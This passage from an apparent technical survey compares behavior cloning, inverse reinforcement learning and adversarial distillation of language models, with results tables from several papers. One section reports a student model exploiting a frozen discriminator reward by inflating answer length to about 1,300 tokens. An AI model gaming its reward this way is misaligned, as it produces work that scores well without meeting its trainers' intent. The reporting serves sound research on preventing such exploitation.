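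Suppose the learner has missed a turn, the demonstrated street has a soft value of 5, driving farther away leads to a value of 0, and γ is 0.9. If the penalty keeps rewards on the unfamiliar street near zero, turning back has a Q-value of about 4.5 and driving on has a Q-value of about 0, so the policy turns back with probability of about 0.99. The learner can apply the penalty on that street only if it has samples from there, which it gets through practice. When IQ-Learn runs on demonstrations alone, it has to generalize from them, as cloning does.

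### When cloning is enough

The study of routes in Google Maps gave compounding errors as a reason to prefer a learned reward, since a cloned policy's shortfall can grow with the square of the trip's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning need not produce this quadratic growth.

In this setting, an episode has H steps and a total reward between 0 and R. The learner has n demonstrations and chooses from a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. The usual argument starts from an error rate per step of about log|Π|/n. Over H steps, the chance of at least one error can be H times as large, and an error can reduce the total reward by up to R. If the reward at each step is at most 1, then R = H and the learner's shortfall relative to the expert can grow with H².

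Foster and colleagues prove a better bound for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the standard choice in practice. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The number of steps now appears only through R. Minimizing the logarithmic loss is maximum likelihood estimation over whole trajectories, so it limits the chance of making any error in an episode, not just the average error per step. Until its first error, the learner visits the same states as the expert, so this chance is the same on the expert's trajectories as on the learner's. If the learner leaves the demonstrated route on 2 percent of trips, it loses at most 2 percent of R, however badly those trips go afterward.

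They also prove that in the worst case, a learner that can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches does no better than this, up to a constant factor. But if the policy has separate parameters for every step, the quadratic growth returns, and asking the expert can help. If the expert acts randomly, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H², even for learners that can ask. If no candidate policy matches the expert, a small error at each step can again add up over the episode, and more data will not remove it.

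The experimental results match the theory. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the imitator had the same network architecture as the expert, the shortfall did not grow with episode length. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert.

This weakens a standard argument against cloning, but it doesn't show that practice is useless. The result compares cloning with asking the expert, not with adversarial imitation, and Foster and colleagues point to other work in which practice without the expert improves the dependence on episode length. The bound is also uninformative when demonstrations are scarce. With four demonstrations, as in some of GAIL's original tests, and δ = 0.05, the bound is 8.8R even for two candidate policies, although the shortfall can never exceed R. The theorem also doesn't cover a small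 language model that imitates a much larger one, because the small model probably can't represent the larger model's behavior.

### Learning from examples of success

Cloning requires actions, so it is impossible when people supply only examples of the result, such as photographs of a finished task. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) learn a reward from such examples. Their method, VICE, assigns label 1 to the success states and label 0 to the states that the current policy visits. It uses the discriminator from adversarial IRL, so the policy's states are again used to estimate the partition function's part of the gradient.

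The method trains the policy to make success likely either at every step or at least once in an episode. Fu and colleagues compared it with a classifier trained once, using states from a random policy as negative examples. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Aim | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
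| Maze | Every step | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | At least once | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | Every step | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | At least once | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing an object | Every step | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pushing an object | At least once | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The ant started three meters from its goal, so with the fixed classifier it made almost no progress or ended up farther away. A random policy hardly moves the ant, so the classifier probably had no negative examples from most of the path. VICE even beat reinforcement learning on the true success signal in the two harder tasks. That signal was 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere, which gives a policy little guidance until it first succeeds.

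The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of current negatives, because VICE also uses the policy's action probabilities and the plain classifier does not. The fixed negatives were also unusually poor. A stronger test would freeze a classifier trained against a competent policy.

### Why a frozen reward is open to exploitation

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, ran such a test. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a small student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only the text of its answers. The discriminator D scores an answer y to a prompt x, and it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt by minimizing

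−log σ(D(x, y_teacher) − D(x, y_student)),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The student then uses D as its reward for reinforcement learning.

In the frozen version, the discriminator trained for two passes on the output of a student already fine-tuned on the teacher's answers, then stopped updating. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was exploiting the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning from the student's new answers.

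The frozen discriminator was trained on realistic negatives, but only from the student before reinforcement learning. Its loss constrains the scores of the teacher's answers and of answers like those the student gave then. All other scores are extrapolated, and some will be too high. Reinforcement learning optimizes for high scores, so it tends to find these errors. If the discriminator keeps training, a newly discovered type of answer enters the data as a negative example and its score falls, just as route D loses reward once the sampler samples it.

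*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) makes this failure easier to inspect because its discriminator uses only eight features of an answer: its helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another language model, the shares of five topics, and its length. The discriminator is a logistic classifier on these features, their squares and their products, and the reward is the logarithm of its output. The demonstrations are answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and for children, and each audience has its own discriminator.

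After supervised fine-tuning, the frozen discriminator for adults gave length a weight of 2.57 and squared length a weight of 2.75, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. During reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Ignoring products with other features, that increase in length multiplies the discriminator's odds that an answer is a demonstration by about 11. By the end, a randomly chosen demonstration outscored a randomly chosen answer from the student only about 8 percent of the time. With an updated discriminator, answers stayed near 650 tokens, and the demonstration scored higher about 54 percent of the time.

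Wiliński and colleagues repeated the comparison without the length feature. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Qwen2.5-3B model, not counting ties.

| Starting point | Length feature | Frozen discriminator | Updated discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
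| Original model | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 79.0 percent, so the frozen reward with the length feature made the fine-tuned model much worse. Without that feature, updating the discriminator made little difference. For the original model, removing the length feature helped more than updating the discriminator did. Negatives from the current learner therefore help mainly when the reward contains something exploitable. The discriminator in GAD is a large neural network that reads the whole answer, so nobody can list its exploitable features in advance and remove them.

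### Keeping some earlier negatives

Updating the discriminator with only the latest samples can also let old mistakes return. If a student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, invented facts disappear from the negative examples. The discriminator may then stop penalizing them, and the student may go back to inventing facts. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) draw half of each discriminator batch from comparisons with earlier versions of the student to prevent this. They store 4,096 comparisons, which cover about 16 training steps. The student still learns only from its new answers.

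The best possible score is the log density ratio from the matching view, log(teacher's probability / negatives' probability), plus a constant for each prompt. Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect of older negatives with two types of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80 percent of the time, and the current student gives it 20 percent of the time. With current negatives only, A's score exceeds B's by

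log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16, or about 2.77.

If earlier students gave A half the time and supply half of the negatives, A makes up 35 percent of the negatives and B makes up 65 percent. The gap is then

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = log 7.43, or about 2.01.

A still scores higher, but the student's latest change affects the reward less. The maximum-entropy reward gap for this teacher would be log 4, or 1.39, whatever the student did.

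The older negatives also introduce an error. Suppose the student now chooses A 80 percent of the time, as the teacher does, while the stored answers are still evenly divided. Negatives from the current student alone would give a gap of zero. The mixture of current and stored answers is 65 percent A and 35 percent B, so the gap is 0.77, and the reward pushes the student past the teacher's share of A. Guided cost learning also reuses old samples, but it corrects for their origin with importance weights, which this method lacks. With only 16 steps in storage, the error should be small unless the student changes quickly. Ma and colleagues prove that the mixture gives a more accurate reward if it reduces random variation by more than the squared error it adds, but they assume this condition and don't verify it in training.

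The experiments used two student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three language models judged their answers on four sets of prompts. A score of 50 means the answer was judged equal to a reference answer. Using older negatives raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, which uses only current negatives, for each combination of student and judge. Scores were higher with older negatives in all 24 individual comparisons. The discriminator used the same number of examples and updates in both methods, so extra discriminator training does not explain the gain.

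The agreement is weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would be, because the comparisons share prompts, reference answers and trained students. Each student had only three training runs per method. In the one run analyzed in detail, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers varied less and fell below chance once instead of six times. That fits the proposed explanation, but each student generated its own negatives, so a steadier student could have produced the same pattern.

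### Contrast compared with supervised fine-tuning

The experiments on frozen and older negatives compare contrastive methods with one another. Testing whether contrast is worth using at all requires comparing these methods with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

Ye and colleagues found GAD ahead for all five students on all four sets of prompts, by 0.5 to 2.2 points on the same 50-point scale. The largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 52.1 on the main test, compared with 50.6 after fine-tuning and 51.7 for the teacher. However, GAD's answers were longer in all 20 comparisons, averaging 439 tokens for this student compared with 319 after fine-tuning. The judge was told to consider the level of detail, so some of the gain may reflect a preference for longer answers. Length may also have influenced the human raters, who saw the same answers and, in almost all comparisons, chose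 GAD's more than half the time and the alternative less than 30 percent of the time.

When Ma and colleagues reran GAD, its average lead over supervised fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and judge. With older negatives added, the lead ranged from 1.4 to 3.8 points. A contrastive method was therefore ahead under every judge, but the size of its lead depended as much on the choice of negatives and judge as on the use of contrast.

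Some contrastive methods also use information that fine-tuning lacks. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a discriminator on worked solutions to questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine. They label a learner's solution positive if its final answer matches the demonstration's, which avoids most false negatives. The negatives are learner solutions with a different answer and demonstrations with deliberately inserted errors.

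The discriminator can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly with the last-token version, which was usually the most stable. The final column gives the results of reinforcement learning that simply rewards correct answers.

| Questions | Model | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
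| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| General (MMLU-Pro) | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| General (MMLU-Pro) | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| General (MMLU-Pro) | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Medical (MedReason) | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Medical (MedReason) | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
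| Medical (MedReason) | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

The learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, but only the arithmetic gains are clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The table has no scores for the models before training, so part of the arithmetic gap could be because fine-tuning on human-written solutions made capable models worse. Scoring every token was risky, since Qwen2.5-7B trained this way reached only 38.4 percent on arithmetic, far below fine-tuning.

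In an additional arithmetic experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 31 percent without answer matching and 56 percent with it, while the inserted errors added at most 2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing which of the learner's solutions were correct, not from contrast with the learner's behavior itself. If the demonstrations have correct answers, a program can reward matching them directly, and this check did better than the learned reward in all nine cases. Fanconi and colleagues also used the learned reward to choose among 16 sampled solutions, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings, and to locate the step where a solution first went wrong.

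The features Wiliński and colleagues chose also bring in outside information, because a 27-billion-parameter model scores helpfulness and harmlessness. Their full method, with the length feature and an updated discriminator, had the following win rates against the original models.

| Model and data | Fine-tuning | Learned reward only | Fine-tuning, then learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
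| Qwen2.5-3B, 500 demonstrations | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B, 4,000 demonstrations | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 general prompts | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

Adding the learned reward after fine-tuning improved the result in every row. Using the learned reward instead of fine-tuning helped when demonstrations were scarce and on the general prompts, but hurt on the main data set. All these figures rely on a single judge model, and their statistical intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

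Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, which could help regardless of the reward. Wiliński and colleagues tested this by optimizing the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, with no discriminator and no comparison with demonstrations. Starting from the fine-tuned Qwen model, this reached 73.8 percent, worse than fine-tuning alone and well below the 85.8 percent reached with the learned reward, so contrast with the demonstrations clearly helped on Qwen. On Gemma, optimizing the scores directly did better, reaching 75.9 percent compared with 61.8 percent for the learned reward.
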